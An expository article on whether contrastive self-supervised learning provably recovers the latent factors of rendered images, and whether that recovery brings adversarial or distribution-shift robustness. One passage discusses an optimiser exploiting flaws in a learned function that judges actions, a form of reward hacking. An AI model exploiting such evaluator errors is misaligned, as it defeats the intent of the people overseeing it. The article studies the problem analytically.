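# Do self-supervised objectives recover the causes of images, and does recovery bring robustness?

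## Latent factors, self-supervised learning and two kinds of robustness

One can describe an image as the product of a few hidden causes. A picture of a hare depends on the animal, its position, orientation and colour, and the colour and direction of the light. Researchers call these causes *latent factors* because they shape the pixels but are not listed in the image file.

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled images, using a task made from the images themselves. Researchers do not yet know how far such training recovers the latent factors. A separate question is whether a model that has recovered them keeps working when someone tampers with its input, or when conditions drift away from the training data. Several researchers have expected recovery to bring robustness, and testing this requires fairly exact definitions of both.

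### A hare on coloured ground

Recovery is hard to test on photographs because their true factors are unknown. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced 3DIdent, a dataset of rendered images of a teapot under a spotlight. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) added six more objects, including a hare, to create Causal3DIdent.

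One picture from it shows a coloured hare hovering above coloured ground. Three numbers give the hare's position, three its rotation and one its hue. Another number gives the ground's hue, and two more give the spotlight's hue and its position on a half-circle around the scene. Together with the object's class, these make eleven latent factors, written as a list $z$.

The rendering program is the *mixing function* $f$, which turns $z$ into an image $x = f(z)$. Each image is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The possible images of each object class therefore form a ten-dimensional surface in a 150,528-dimensional space. The set of possible images is called the *data manifold*, and almost every array of pixel values lies outside it.

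An *encoder* $g$ is the trained network that maps an image to a shorter list of numbers, its representation. Recovery depends on the combined map $h = g \circ f$ from the true factors to the representation. (Zimmermann and colleagues call the generator $g$ and the encoder $f$.) The theory usually assumes that $f$ is smooth and invertible, so that no two settings of the factors give the same image. A plain ball breaks this assumption, because its orientation can change without changing the image.

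### Causes among the factors

In 3DIdent every factor varies independently of the rest. In Causal3DIdent some factors depend on others, and a *structural causal model* describes how. As Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set it out, such a model gives each variable an assignment

$$X_i := m_i(\text{parents of } X_i,\; U_i),$$

where the parents are the variable's direct causes, $m_i$ is a fixed rule or mechanism, and $U_i$ is random noise, independent of the noise in the other assignments.

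The hare's colour follows such a rule. Von Kügelgen and colleagues draw the hues of the ground and spotlight at random between −1 and 1, then draw the hare's hue from a bell curve centred on their average, to imitate the camouflage of Arctic and snowshoe hares. A cow's hue is centred on −0.35 whatever the ground looks like.

An *intervention* overrides one assignment and leaves the others unchanged. Setting the ground's hue to 0.6 and the spotlight's to 0.2 moves the centre for the hare's hue to 0.4. Painting the hare to fix its hue at 0.4 does not change the ground's hue, which still falls anywhere between −1 and 1. Someone who *sees* a hare of hue 0.4 can reasonably guess that the ground's hue is positive, because the two are correlated in the data, but that reasoning fails if the hare was painted. A purely statistical model represents the correlation but not the direction of causation.

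A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant, while a soft intervention replaces the rule that determines it, for example with one that makes hares stand out from the ground. Either kind may change a single factor and still alter many pixels. In the extreme case Schölkopf and colleagues give, a change of lighting or camera view may alter every pixel.

### Learning from unlabelled images

A still image shows only one view of a scene, so most methods create a second. They make two randomly altered copies of the image, for example by cropping it, flipping it or distorting its colours, and train the encoder to give both copies nearby representations. If this is the only objective, the encoder can satisfy it by mapping every image to the same point, which makes the representations useless. Researchers call this collapse, and methods differ largely in how they prevent it.

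*Contrastive learning* prevents collapse to a constant representation by comparing each image with others. Training pulls the representations of two views of the same hare together and pushes them away from those of the teapots and cows in the same batch, which is impossible if every image has the same representation. SimCLR is a well-known method of this kind, and most of the proofs concern its loss, InfoNCE.

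*Non-contrastive* methods use only matching pairs. BYOL compares the encoder's output with that of a second network, whose weights are a moving average of the encoder's. SimSiam blocks the training signal through one of its two branches. Barlow Twins computes a table of correlations between the components of the two views' representations and pushes it towards the identity matrix, so that matching components agree and different components are uncorrelated.

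*Predictive* learning hides part of the data and trains a model to predict it from the rest. This works well for text, where a finite vocabulary lets the model assign a probability to each candidate for the missing word. There is no comparable list of candidates for a missing patch of pixels. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids this problem by predicting the representation of the missing part, or of the next moment in a video, rather than its pixels. Collapse is a risk here too, because a representation that is the same for every input is very easy to predict.

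When a model trains on altered views of an image, the alterations determine which factors its representation can keep. If two views of a hare differ in colour, the hare's hue doesn't help to match them, but its position does. Von Kügelgen and colleagues call the factors that an augmentation leaves unchanged *content* and those it may change *style*. They write $z = (c, s)$ and model the altered view as $f(c, \tilde{s})$, which is the same renderer applied to the same content and a new style. In causal terms, the second view is a counterfactual that shows how the same hare would have looked in different light. The split depends on the augmentation rather than the picture, so position is content when only colour is distorted but becomes style when the views also differ in position.

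Their model lets content influence style, as an animal's class influences its hue, but not the reverse. The model is also an idealisation, because real augmentations act on pixels. A colour filter applied to a finished image only roughly matches what the renderer would have drawn under different lighting.

### Grades of recovery

*Identifiability* is a guarantee that every optimal solution of the training task recovers the true factors, up to some stated ambiguity. For a general nonlinear $f$, no such guarantee exists without further assumptions about how the data arose, so every theorem in the field relies on such assumptions. The theorems differ in how much ambiguity they leave. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) define three standard classes by the form of the map $h$, for representations with as many components as there are factors. Von Kügelgen and colleagues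 add a fourth, for groups of factors. The examples below use two factors, the object's hue $u$ and the ground's hue $v$.

| Grade | Form of the map | A representation that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor, up to order and scale | $h(z) = PDz$, with $P$ a reordering and $D$ a rescaling | $(2v,\; -u)$ |
| Each factor, up to a curve of its own | each component is an invertible function of one factor | $(v^3,\; \tanh u)$ |
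| Linear | $h(z) = Az + k$, with $A$ invertible | $(u+v,\; u-v)$ |
| Block | $\hat{c} = h(c)$, with $h$ any invertible function of the group | $(u+v^3,\; v)$ |

A representation is *disentangled* if each of its parts encodes a separate factor. Both of the factor-by-factor grades produce disentangled representations. Linear recovery mixes the factors but loses no information, and a single linear layer can undo the mixing. Zimmermann and colleagues consider it sufficient for many practical uses, where another model will be trained on top anyway. It is not enough for someone who wants to change only the hare's colour by adjusting one component.

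Block-identifiability requires the block to contain all the information about the content and none about the style beyond what the content implies. A block that has dropped hue still allows a guess at it, since cows and horses tend towards different colours in this dataset. The limit on style information makes this seemingly weak definition meaningful. Applied to all factors together, it would require almost nothing, because the raw image already determines every factor if $f$ is invertible.

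How much recovery is enough depends on what the representation is used for. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examine this question for causal estimates in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*. Recovering a factor up to an unknown curve is enough if the factor is a confounder, a common cause that the analysis only has to adjust for, but not if it is the treatment or the outcome, unless additional information is available. For example, estimating how much the hare's hue changes when the ground's hue changes by 0.1 requires both hues on their own scales.

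### Two scores

Experiments on rendered images can check recovery directly, because the true factors are on file. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, measures how well a factor can be predicted from the representation. The experimenter fits a regression from representation to factor and computes

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (z - \hat{z})^2}{\sum (z - \bar{z})^2},$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the regression's prediction and $\bar{z}$ the factor's average. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. With a linear regression, $R^2$ tests for linear recovery, which is how Zimmermann and colleagues use it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues test for block recovery, so they fit a nonlinear regression instead. The choice of regression is part of the result, and two $R^2$ values from different kinds are not comparable.

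The mean correlation coefficient, MCC, tests whether single components match single factors. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, gives the usual recipe. Compute the correlation between every true factor and every component. Pair each factor with a different component so that the absolute correlations add up to as much as possible. Then average over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \left|\text{corr}\left(z_i, \hat{z}_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|,$$

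where $D$ is the number of factors and $\pi$ the pairing.

The two scores can and should differ for some encoders. Suppose the hues $u$ and $v$ vary independently and equally widely, as in 3DIdent, and the representation is $(u+v,\, u-v)$. A linear regression recovers both hues exactly, so $R^2 = 1$. But each component correlates with each hue at only $1/\sqrt{2}$ in absolute value, so the MCC is 0.71. MCC also depends on the type of correlation used. A component equal to $v^3$ scores about 0.92 against $v$ with ordinary correlation, and 1 with rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. Neither score is reliable in all conditions. When the factors are themselves correlated, as the hare's hue is with the ground's, Joshi and colleagues find that MCC can be high for an encoder that has not separated any of them.

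### Attacks and shifts

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model errs. "Slightly" needs a number, the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. Image models usually scale each colour value to lie between 0 and 1, in 255 steps, and a common budget is 8/255. Every value in the picture may then move up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The attacker looks for

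$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \text{loss}(x + \delta,\, y),$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Zack M. Davis, 2024), a LessWrong essay, explains the standard way to find such a $\delta$. Training computes how the loss changes with each of the network's parameters and adjusts them to reduce it. An attacker instead computes how the loss changes with each pixel and adjusts the pixels to increase it. If a step takes $\delta$ outside the budget, the attacker brings it back within the budget before the next step.

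A hypothetical classifier that adds up all 150,528 values of the hare image, each weighted by plus or minus 0.001, shows why 3% can be enough. Random noise of size 8/255 mostly cancels out and typically moves the total by about 0.01. If every value moves by that amount in the direction of its own weight, the changes add up and the total moves by 4.7. Real networks are not linear, but small changes accumulate over many pixels in them too.

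*Adversarial robustness* is correct behaviour under every perturbation within the budget. Experimenters mostly measure it by attacking the model and counting the answers that stay correct. This count is an upper limit on robustness, because a better attack could find more errors. The budget is a proxy for the real goal, which is that the model's answer changes only when a person's would. Schölkopf and colleagues describe the usual ball of permitted perturbations as a crude approximation to human robustness.

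*Distribution shift* is a difference between training and test data that no adversary has chosen. If the colour rule for hares stops holding, so that they no longer match the ground, a classifier that relied on low contrast to spot them will miss many of them. Robustness to distribution shift is measured by the average error on the new data, whereas an attack looks for the worst case around each image.

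Schölkopf and colleagues describe both kinds of robustness with one formula, the worst error over a set of permitted changes. For distribution shift the set contains interventions on the causal model, and for attacks it contains perturbations. These changes lead to different kinds of images. The renderer can still produce a hare in a new colour from some setting of $z$, but it generally can't produce a hare with a carefully chosen pattern of pixel noise added.

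Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, care about this because an optimiser can exploit a learned function's errors even when nobody means harm. Suppose a system contains a learned function that judges whether an action looks good, and the function is right on nearly all ordinary inputs. Davis points out that using it to steer an enormous search is still unsafe, because the search will turn up highly optimised inputs that the function may misjudge. Davis describes a 2018 disagreement between two alignment researchers about such flaws. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that a powerful enough intelligence would always find them in functions learned by gradient descent. Paul Christiano thought that larger models and more data would probably let training on adversarial examples remove them. Davis leans cautiously towards Christiano. In a comment on Davis's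 essay, Wei Dai objects that such training needs a definition of which changes the attacker may make, and that it is unclear what definition would fit a superintelligence optimising the world.

### The causal hypothesis

Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, attribute adversarial examples to the direction of a model's predictions. *Causal* prediction infers effects from causes, as the renderer does when it turns factors into an image, while *anticausal* prediction infers causes from effects. Naming the animal in a picture is anticausal, and so is everything an encoder does with these scenes.

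Kilbertus and colleagues argue that the direction matters because a physical mechanism stays the same whatever its input. The renderer draws a purple hare by the same rules as a brown one, even if every hare so far was brown. The inverse lacks this stability, since the probability that a certain grey shape is a hare depends on how common hares are in the population. An inverse can also be harder to compute or more sensitive to small errors than the original function. Factoring the product of two primes is much harder than multiplying them, and in many physical problems a tiny change in the measured effect greatly changes the inferred cause. A network that learns the inverse directly can still do very well on new images from the training distribution, which they call weak generalisation. They do not expect it to achieve strong generalisation, which extends beyond the range of the training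 data, and they count adversarial examples among its failures.

Their remedy is to search a finite list of possible causes, using the true renderer to render each one and comparing the result with the image. They prove that this procedure always finds a valid cause if there is one, and conclude that it "cannot be fooled".

The proof is sound but establishes less than the phrase suggests, because it requires an exact match. A hare image with a perturbation of 8/255 matches no rendering, so the procedure returns no answer. Kilbertus and colleagues accept this for heavily manipulated images and regard the refusal as correct, but an attacker who only wants the hare to go unrecognised has then succeeded. To classify the perturbed image, one has to accept near matches, say within $\varepsilon$. Then a teapot can pass for the hare only if some rendered teapot lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the original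 hare image. That seems very unlikely for hares and teapots at this perturbation size, but it depends on the renderer and the objects. The procedure also still needs a true renderer and enough computation for the search.

Schölkopf and colleagues restate the idea three years later in more general and more guarded terms. The same set of handwritten digits can come from different causal arrangements. If someone tells a writer which digits to write, the label causes the image, and a classifier predicts anticausally. If people look at finished images and label them, the image causes the label, and the classifier predicts in the causal direction. For the causal setting, they hypothesize that if a predictor approximates the causal mechanism, "adversarial examples should be harder to find", because such a mechanism is by definition valid under every permitted intervention. As support they cite analysis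 by synthesis, a type of defence that classifies images by modeling how they arise. They add in a footnote that attacks may still exploit weaknesses in the approximation.

Both papers thus attribute robustness to models of the mechanism, either $f$ itself or a labelling process that starts from the image. Neither claims that a feed-forward encoder will resist attack once it has recovered the latent factors. Such an encoder approximates $f^{-1}$, the anticausal direction, and Kilbertus and colleagues write that there is "no reason to expect the encoder to generalize strongly". The hope that recovery alone brings robustness extends their argument and goes against part of it. It also assumes that training on unlabelled images brings $g$ close to $f^{-1}$.

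## Proofs that contrastive learning recovers latent factors

Training on single unlabelled images cannot bring $g$ close to $f^{-1}$ without assumptions about the factors or the renderer. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved this in 1999 for *nonlinear independent component analysis*, the task of recovering independent factors from a nonlinear mixture. Much of the later work avoids this limit by adding information to the data, usually a second view of each image.

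### Two worlds with the same images

Suppose two factors $u$ and $v$ vary independently, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Their joint density is

$$p(u,v) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(u^2+v^2)/2},$$

which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. Now turn the plane by 45 degrees:

$$u' = \frac{u-v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v' = \frac{u+v}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

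Because $u'^2+v'^2 = u^2+v^2$ and a rotation preserves area, $(u',v')$ has the same density as $(u,v)$, so the new factors are also independent standard Gaussians. If a second renderer $f'$ rotates its inputs back by 45 degrees and then applies $f$, it draws the same image from $(u',v')$ that $f$ draws from $(u,v)$.

If $u$ is the object's hue and $v$ is the ground's, each factor controls one hue in the first world, but each changes both hues in the second. Both worlds produce the same images with the same frequencies, so no method that uses only the images can tell the worlds apart, however many images it has.

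A linear map can still recover the latents after a rotation. But $f$ may be any smooth invertible function, so one can also turn each point by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, which twists the plane into a spiral. This rotates every circle around the origin onto itself and again leaves the density unchanged, but no linear map can undo it.

Other continuous distributions do not help, because a separate function can make each factor Gaussian before the rotation and another can restore its original distribution afterwards. When $f$ is linear, however, the Gaussian is a special case, and independent non-Gaussian factors can be recovered up to order and scale. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a related result in 2019. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without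 inductive biases, meaning built-in restrictions or preferences, on both the model and the data.

### What a second view adds

Now suppose that every image comes with a partner whose factors are the same except for a little Gaussian noise, equally strong in all directions. The twist becomes detectable because it turns neighbouring points by different angles if they lie at different distances from the origin. This changes the distance between them, so after the twist the partners no longer scatter evenly around the originals. The 45-degree rotation preserves all distances, so it remains undetectable.

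Laplace noise also exposes the rotation. Under this noise, the probability of a step falls as $|\Delta u| + |\Delta v|$ grows. A step of 0.1 in both hues has length 0.2 by this measure. Along axes turned by 45 degrees, the same step is 0.14 in one direction and 0 in the other, so its length is 0.14. An observer who knows the noise is Laplace and sees enough pairs can therefore find the true axes.

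Contrastive learning never computes these distances between factors, which it can't see. It trains the encoder to recognise which images are partners. In the notation used so far, the InfoNCE loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \frac{e^{g(x)^\top g(\tilde{x})/\tau}}{e^{g(x)^\top g(\tilde{x})/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{g(x)^\top g(x_i^-)/\tau}}\right].$$

Here $x$ is an image, called the anchor, and $\tilde{x}$ is its partner in a *positive pair*. The $x_i^-$ are $M$ *negatives*, images drawn at random from the whole dataset. Most versions scale each representation to length 1, so the dot product $g(x)^\top g(\tilde{x})$ is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A lower temperature $\tau$ amplifies differences in similarity.

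The fraction is the probability that a classifier with these similarities would assign to the true partner among the $M+1$ candidates. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over pairs and negatives. For example, with two negatives and $\tau = 0.5$, an anchor that has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0 and −0.2 to the negatives gives exponentials of 6.05, 1 and 0.67. The true partner gets a probability of 0.78, and the loss is 0.24. A collapsed encoder assigns each candidate a probability of one third, for a loss of 1.10.

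### From a guessing game to a linear map

Zimmermann and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the encoder with the lowest possible InfoNCE loss recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. They assume that $f$ is invertible and that the factors $z$ lie on the unit sphere in $N$ dimensions, to match the usual scaling of the representations. The marginal distribution, which describes single images, must be uniform, so that every point on the sphere is equally likely. The partner's factors must follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution around the anchor's:

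$$p(\tilde{z} \mid z) = \frac{e^{\kappa z^\top \tilde{z}}}{C_p}.$$

This distribution is the counterpart of the Gaussian on a sphere. Its density peaks at $\tilde{z} = z$ and falls off equally in all directions, faster for larger $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, the density is only about seven times as high at $z$ as at the opposite point of the sphere.

The proof first rewrites the loss. When $M$ is very large, the single positive term in the denominator hardly matters, and the sum over negatives, divided by $M$, approaches an average over all images. Because the factors are uniform, this average is an integral over the sphere divided by the sphere's area $|\mathcal{Z}|$. With $h = g \circ f$, the loss, apart from constants, therefore approaches the average of $-\log q_h(\tilde{z} \mid z)$ over positive pairs, where

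$$q_h(\tilde{z} \mid z) = \frac{e^{h(z)^\top h(\tilde{z})/\tau}}{C_h(z)}, \qquad C_h(z) = \int e^{h(z)^\top h(z')/\tau}\, dz'.$$

One can read $q_h$ as the encoder's implicit model of where partners lie. The average is the cross-entropy between the true distribution $p$ and this model, which is lowest when the two are equal. The rewriting requires a uniform marginal because otherwise the average over negatives would give some regions of the sphere more weight than others.

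The next step compares the two formulas. If $q_h = p$, their exponents can differ only by a term that does not depend on $\tilde{z}$. Zimmermann and colleagues let the encoder's outputs have length $\sqrt{\tau\kappa}$, which a trainable scale factor at the end of the network can provide. Setting $\tilde{z} = z$ then makes both exponents equal to $\kappa$, so the extra term is zero and

$$h(z)^\top h(\tilde{z}) = \tau\kappa\; z^\top \tilde{z}$$

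for every pair of points. On a sphere the dot product determines the distance, because $\|z - \tilde{z}\|^2 = 2 - 2z^\top\tilde{z}$. The encoder thus reproduces all distances between the true factors, up to one common scale.

It remains to show that such a map is linear. Zimmermann and colleagues do this by extending the Mazur–Ulam theorem, a classical result about distance-preserving maps, but for exact equality at all points there is a short argument. Let $e_1, \dots, e_N$ be the unit vectors along the axes, and write $r^2 = \tau\kappa$. The images $h(e_i)$ all have length $r$ and are perpendicular to each other, since the $e_i$ are, so they form a new set of axes. For any point $z$ with coordinates $z_i$, the dot product of $h(z)$ with $h(e_i)$ is $r^2 z_i$. This fixes the position of $h(z)$ along every new axis:

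$$h(z) = \sum_i z_i\, h(e_i) = r A z,$$

where $A$ is an orthogonal matrix, a combination of rotations and reflections. Zaliaduonis and colleagues later removed the requirement that the map be differentiable, with a version of the argument that needs the equality only for almost all pairs.

The proof shows that the representation recovers the latent factors up to a linear map that doesn't stretch one direction relative to another. The map can still mix the factors, because the von Mises–Fisher distribution is symmetric around the anchor and so doesn't rule out the 45-degree rotation.

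### Finding the axes

Factors such as position and hue fit more naturally into a box than onto a sphere. For a box, or any other convex region, Zimmermann and colleagues replace the dot product in the loss with a negative distance, $-\delta(g(x), g(\tilde{x}))$, and assume that the partner's density falls as $e^{-\delta(z,\tilde{z})}$. If the two distances match, the optimal encoder recovers the factors up to an affine map. If the distance is also an $L^\alpha$ distance with $\alpha \ge 1$ and $\alpha \ne 2$, the encoder recovers each factor separately, up to order, sign and scale. Laplace noise corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. The result excludes $\alpha = 2$, ordinary Euclidean distance, because it allows the encoder to rotate the axes.

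Experiments with ten artificial factors and a random neural network as $f$ support this. When all assumptions held on the sphere, a linear regression recovered the factors with an $R^2$ of 99.4%, compared with 99.7% for an encoder that Zimmermann and colleagues trained on the true factors. The $R^2$ stayed at or above 98% even when the assumptions about the marginal or the noise were wrong. Separating the factors depended more on the assumptions. The MCC was 98.6% with matching Laplace noise in a box, but it fell to between 44% and 60% when the encoder's output was unbounded and either the true or the assumed noise was Gaussian, compared with 47% for the unprocessed observations.

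Recovery also gets worse when the marginal is too far from uniform. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the distribution of factors narrower than the spread of partners around an anchor, $R^2$ dropped sharply. A random image is then about as close to the anchor as the real partner is, so the model can't tell them apart.

The uniform marginal is a poor description of Causal3DIdent, where a hare's hue clusters around the average of two other hues. Matthes, Han and Shen (2023), in *Towards a Unified Framework of Contrastive Learning for Disentangled Representations*, drop this assumption. They allow any marginal whose support is connected, including one with dependent factors, and write the partner's distribution as

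$$p(\tilde{z} \mid z) = \frac{Q(\tilde{z})}{Z(z)}\, e^{-d(z,\tilde{z})},$$

where $Q$ makes some regions more likely for partners whatever the anchor and $Z(z)$ scales the total to 1. Their loss compares images by a distance $\hat{d}$ plus two trainable terms, one for each image of the pair. At the optimum these terms absorb everything that depends on only one of the images, and the distance between the representations equals $d$. The encoder is then affine in the true factors.

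The analysis also shows that ordinary InfoNCE implicitly assumes $Q = p$, where $p$ is the marginal density. The trainable term for the second image converges to $\log p - \log Q$, and the standard loss leaves this term out. A uniform marginal with a constant $Q$ satisfies the assumption, but so do some other combinations.

The same theorems cover three other losses. Noise-contrastive estimation trains the encoder to tell real pairs from random ones, and the Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan loss comes from a bound on mutual information. The spectral contrastive loss fits the framework only after Matthes and colleagues replace its dot product with an exponential. With a distance of the form $\sum_i (|z_i - \tilde{z}_i|/\sigma_i)^\beta$, training with any of the four losses recovers the individual factors for any positive $\beta$ except 2. Matthes and colleagues note that separate recovery is provably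 impossible when $\beta = 2$, which is the Gaussian case.

In the tests with ten artificial factors, noise-contrastive estimation gave an MCC above 95% in every setting. The spectral loss sometimes fell to about 84%, and InfoNCE fell to 82% on a latent space shaped like a grid of cubes. These results still rely on $\hat{d}$ matching $d$, which requires knowing roughly how partners differ before training starts, and nobody knows this for photographs.

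### Views that share their content

These theorems also require that every factor can change by any amount between an image and its partner. Common augmentations violate this requirement; colour distortion, for example, never moves the hare. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore base their theorems on the split into content $c$, which both views always share, and style $s$.

In the causal model, content causes style through a rule $s := m_s(c, u_s)$, where $u_s$ is noise. An augmentation is a soft intervention that replaces this rule with $\tilde{m}_s(c, u_s, u_A)$, where $u_A$ is the randomness of the augmentation. The content and the noise $u_s$ keep their values from the original image. For example, if the augmentation shifts a hare's hue by a random amount, the new hue still depends on the old one, and therefore on the kind of animal.

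The assumptions about style are fairly loose. Only some style factors need to change in any one pair, as long as each has a chance of changing. The new values must be able to fall anywhere in a small neighbourhood of the old ones. The factors may depend on each other in any way, provided their density is smooth and positive almost everywhere. The mixing function and its inverse must be smooth.

The main result, Theorem 4.4, concerns an encoder that outputs as many numbers as there are content factors, each between 0 and 1, and minimises

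$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|^2 \;-\; H(g(x)).$$

The first term measures *alignment* and is zero only if both views always get the same representation. The second is the differential entropy of the representation, which measures how widely it spreads. For a single output that is uniform between 0 and 1, the entropy is 0, its highest possible value. For one that is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, it is $\log 0.2 \approx -1.6$. As the output shrinks to a single point, the entropy goes to minus infinity, so maximising entropy prevents collapse.

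To characterize the optimum, von Kügelgen and colleagues first build an encoder that reaches it. They recover the content with $f^{-1}$ and then apply the Darmois construction, which replaces the first content factor with its percentile, the second with its percentile among cases with the same value of the first, and so on. The output depends only on content and is uniform on the unit cube, so it has perfect alignment and maximum entropy. Since this encoder has both properties, every other optimal encoder must have them too.

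The proof then shows by contradiction that an optimal encoder's output can depend only on content. Suppose the output depended on some style factor, such as the ground's hue. Since the functions are smooth, the output would vary with hue across a whole region of hues. Augmentation changes the hue within that region with positive probability, so some pairs of views would get different representations, which contradicts perfect alignment.

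The second step of the proof shows that the output preserves all of the content. The map from content to output turns a smooth density into a uniform one, and Zimmermann and colleagues proved that such a map must be invertible. In one dimension, for example, a map that gave two positions of the hare the same output would have a turning point between them. Outputs would concentrate there and create a peak in the density, but a uniform density has no peaks.

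Together the two steps give block-identifiability. InfoNCE fits the theorem because, with unlimited negatives, its numerator acts as an alignment term and its denominator as an estimate of entropy. The link to Barlow Twins is looser, because every optimum of the objective above is also optimal for Barlow Twins, but the reverse may not hold. Von Kügelgen and colleagues left open whether BYOL and SimSiam maximise entropy.

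They also prove two variants, neither of which scales easily to large images. An encoder that is invertible by design can't lose information, so it recovers the content using only the alignment term, applied to its first few outputs. A generative model that assumes the same content-and-style process and exactly matches the distribution of image pairs also recovers the content.

Numerical tests with five content and five style factors mostly agree with the theorem. A nonlinear regression predicted content from the representation with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98 in all settings. The $R^2$ for style was 0.07 when all factors were independent and 0.80 when content caused style, which is consistent with the theorem because content then carries information about style. But the $R^2$ for style was still 0.37 when factors were correlated within each block and independent across blocks. Content carries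 no information about style in that setting, so the trained encoder must have kept some style, which is harder to reconcile with the theorem.

An encoder with fewer outputs than content factors learns a mixture of the content, while one with more fills the spare outputs with style, because that raises the entropy. In *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*, Eastwood, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) found that they could keep style out by increasing the weight of the alignment term until the outputs for the two views matched almost exactly.

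Another weak point is the assumption that style factors can vary freely. If a colour filter always shifts the object's hue and the ground's hue by the same amount, the difference between them is the same in both views, so the encoder will treat it as content. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that real augmentations tend to change several factors together. The theory also assumes that all factors are continuous, although an object's class is discrete. Finally, it describes the best possible encoder given unlimited data rather than the one that training finds.

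### Positive pairs that reach too little

Zimmermann and colleagues require every factor to vary between partners, while von Kügelgen and colleagues require some to stay fixed. Zaliaduonis and colleagues (2026) study what happens to full recovery when some factors stay fixed. They formulate a *diversity condition*, under which partners must be able to reach, from almost any anchor, every region of the latent space that has a positive probability of containing an image. The von Mises–Fisher distribution meets this condition because its density is positive everywhere on the sphere, but an augmentation that leaves even one factor unchanged violates it.

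Picture the factors as points on a globe, with height as the factor that never changes. Partners then always lie on the same circle of latitude. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that under these conditions the true geometry no longer minimises the ordinary InfoNCE loss, even with unlimited negatives. A distorted map does better:

$$h_\lambda(u, v) = \frac{(u, \lambda v)}{\|(u, \lambda v)\|}, \qquad \lambda \text{ slightly below } 1,$$

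where $u$ is the fixed part and $v$ the part that varies. The map shrinks the varying part and pushes points towards the poles. Take two partners a quarter turn apart on the circle at latitude 45 degrees. Their similarity is 0.50 on the true globe and 0.55 after a distortion with $\lambda = 0.9$.

The distortion also makes the representations less evenly spread, which raises the loss. But the rise is slight for a small distortion, because the even spread of the true globe is already optimal. If $\lambda$ falls short of 1 by a small amount $\epsilon$, the gain in similarity lowers the loss in proportion to $\epsilon$, while the less even spread raises it only in proportion to $\epsilon^2$. Some distortion therefore always lowers the total loss.

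The theorem compares exact values of the loss, so a larger network would not help. It is also compatible with the content theorem, which predicts that an encoder with just enough outputs for the content will discard style. Shrinking $v$ is a step towards that.

Zaliaduonis and colleagues attribute the problem to drawing partners from the anchor's circle but negatives from the whole globe. Their corrected loss draws the negatives from the anchor's circle too, and they prove that every rotation or reflection of the true factors then minimises it. They also point out that other maps may minimise it. The twist from the beginning of this section is an example. It turns each circle of latitude by its own angle, which preserves all similarities within a circle. The corrected loss compares only points on the same circle, so its value doesn't change when the circles move relative to one another.

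The experiments used points on a globe and five mixing functions. In the last three columns below, one factor stayed fixed within each positive pair. The scores are $R^2$ from a linear regression, averaged over five runs.

| Mixing function | All factors vary | One fixed, ordinary loss | One fixed, corrected loss | One fixed, ordinary loss, encoder built as the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
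| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Random network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | not available |
| Patches, each rotated separately | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The drop in the second column is much larger than the theorem requires, since the theorem only proves that some distorted map beats the true one. The spiral is an odd case because its results under the ordinary loss varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.33) and the correction didn't improve the average. A linear regression also can't show whether the encoder kept the fixed factor in some curved form, which is all that block-identifiability guarantees.

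The last column shows that a suitable architecture can make up for poor pairs, but those encoders had the structure of the true inverse built in. Nobody knows that structure for photographs, and convolutional networks build in only general facts about images, such as that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. The corrected loss is also impractical, because drawing exact negatives requires knowing the fixed factors, and the substitute, many augmented copies of each anchor, takes a lot of memory. Zaliaduonis and colleagues present the loss as a theoretical diagnostic.

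### Style in spaces of its own

Even where the content theorem applies, its guarantee is limited. Under colour distortion, a component of the representation may mix the hare's position with its rotation, and the hues are lost, which is a problem for someone who later wants to identify flowers. The theorem also does not provide a causal graph. The possibility that content causes style is an assumption of the model, and the encoder does not learn which content factors cause which others.

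Eastwood and colleagues address the loss of style. They create several kinds of pairs using, for example, colour distortion and rotation. In one kind, the two views differ in both transformations. In another, they share the colour distortion but differ in rotation, and in a third, they share the rotation but differ in colour distortion. Each kind trains a separate part of the representation. The part trained on pairs with the same colour distortion can keep colour along with the content, because neither changes within a pair.

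To remove the content from the colour part, Eastwood and colleagues maximise the joint entropy of all parts. A second copy of the content would make the parts dependent and lower the joint entropy, so at the optimum the colour part must be independent of the content part. They prove that the colour part then contains only colour, up to an invertible function. Each style part recovers a single factor, which is more precise than recovering factors only as a block.

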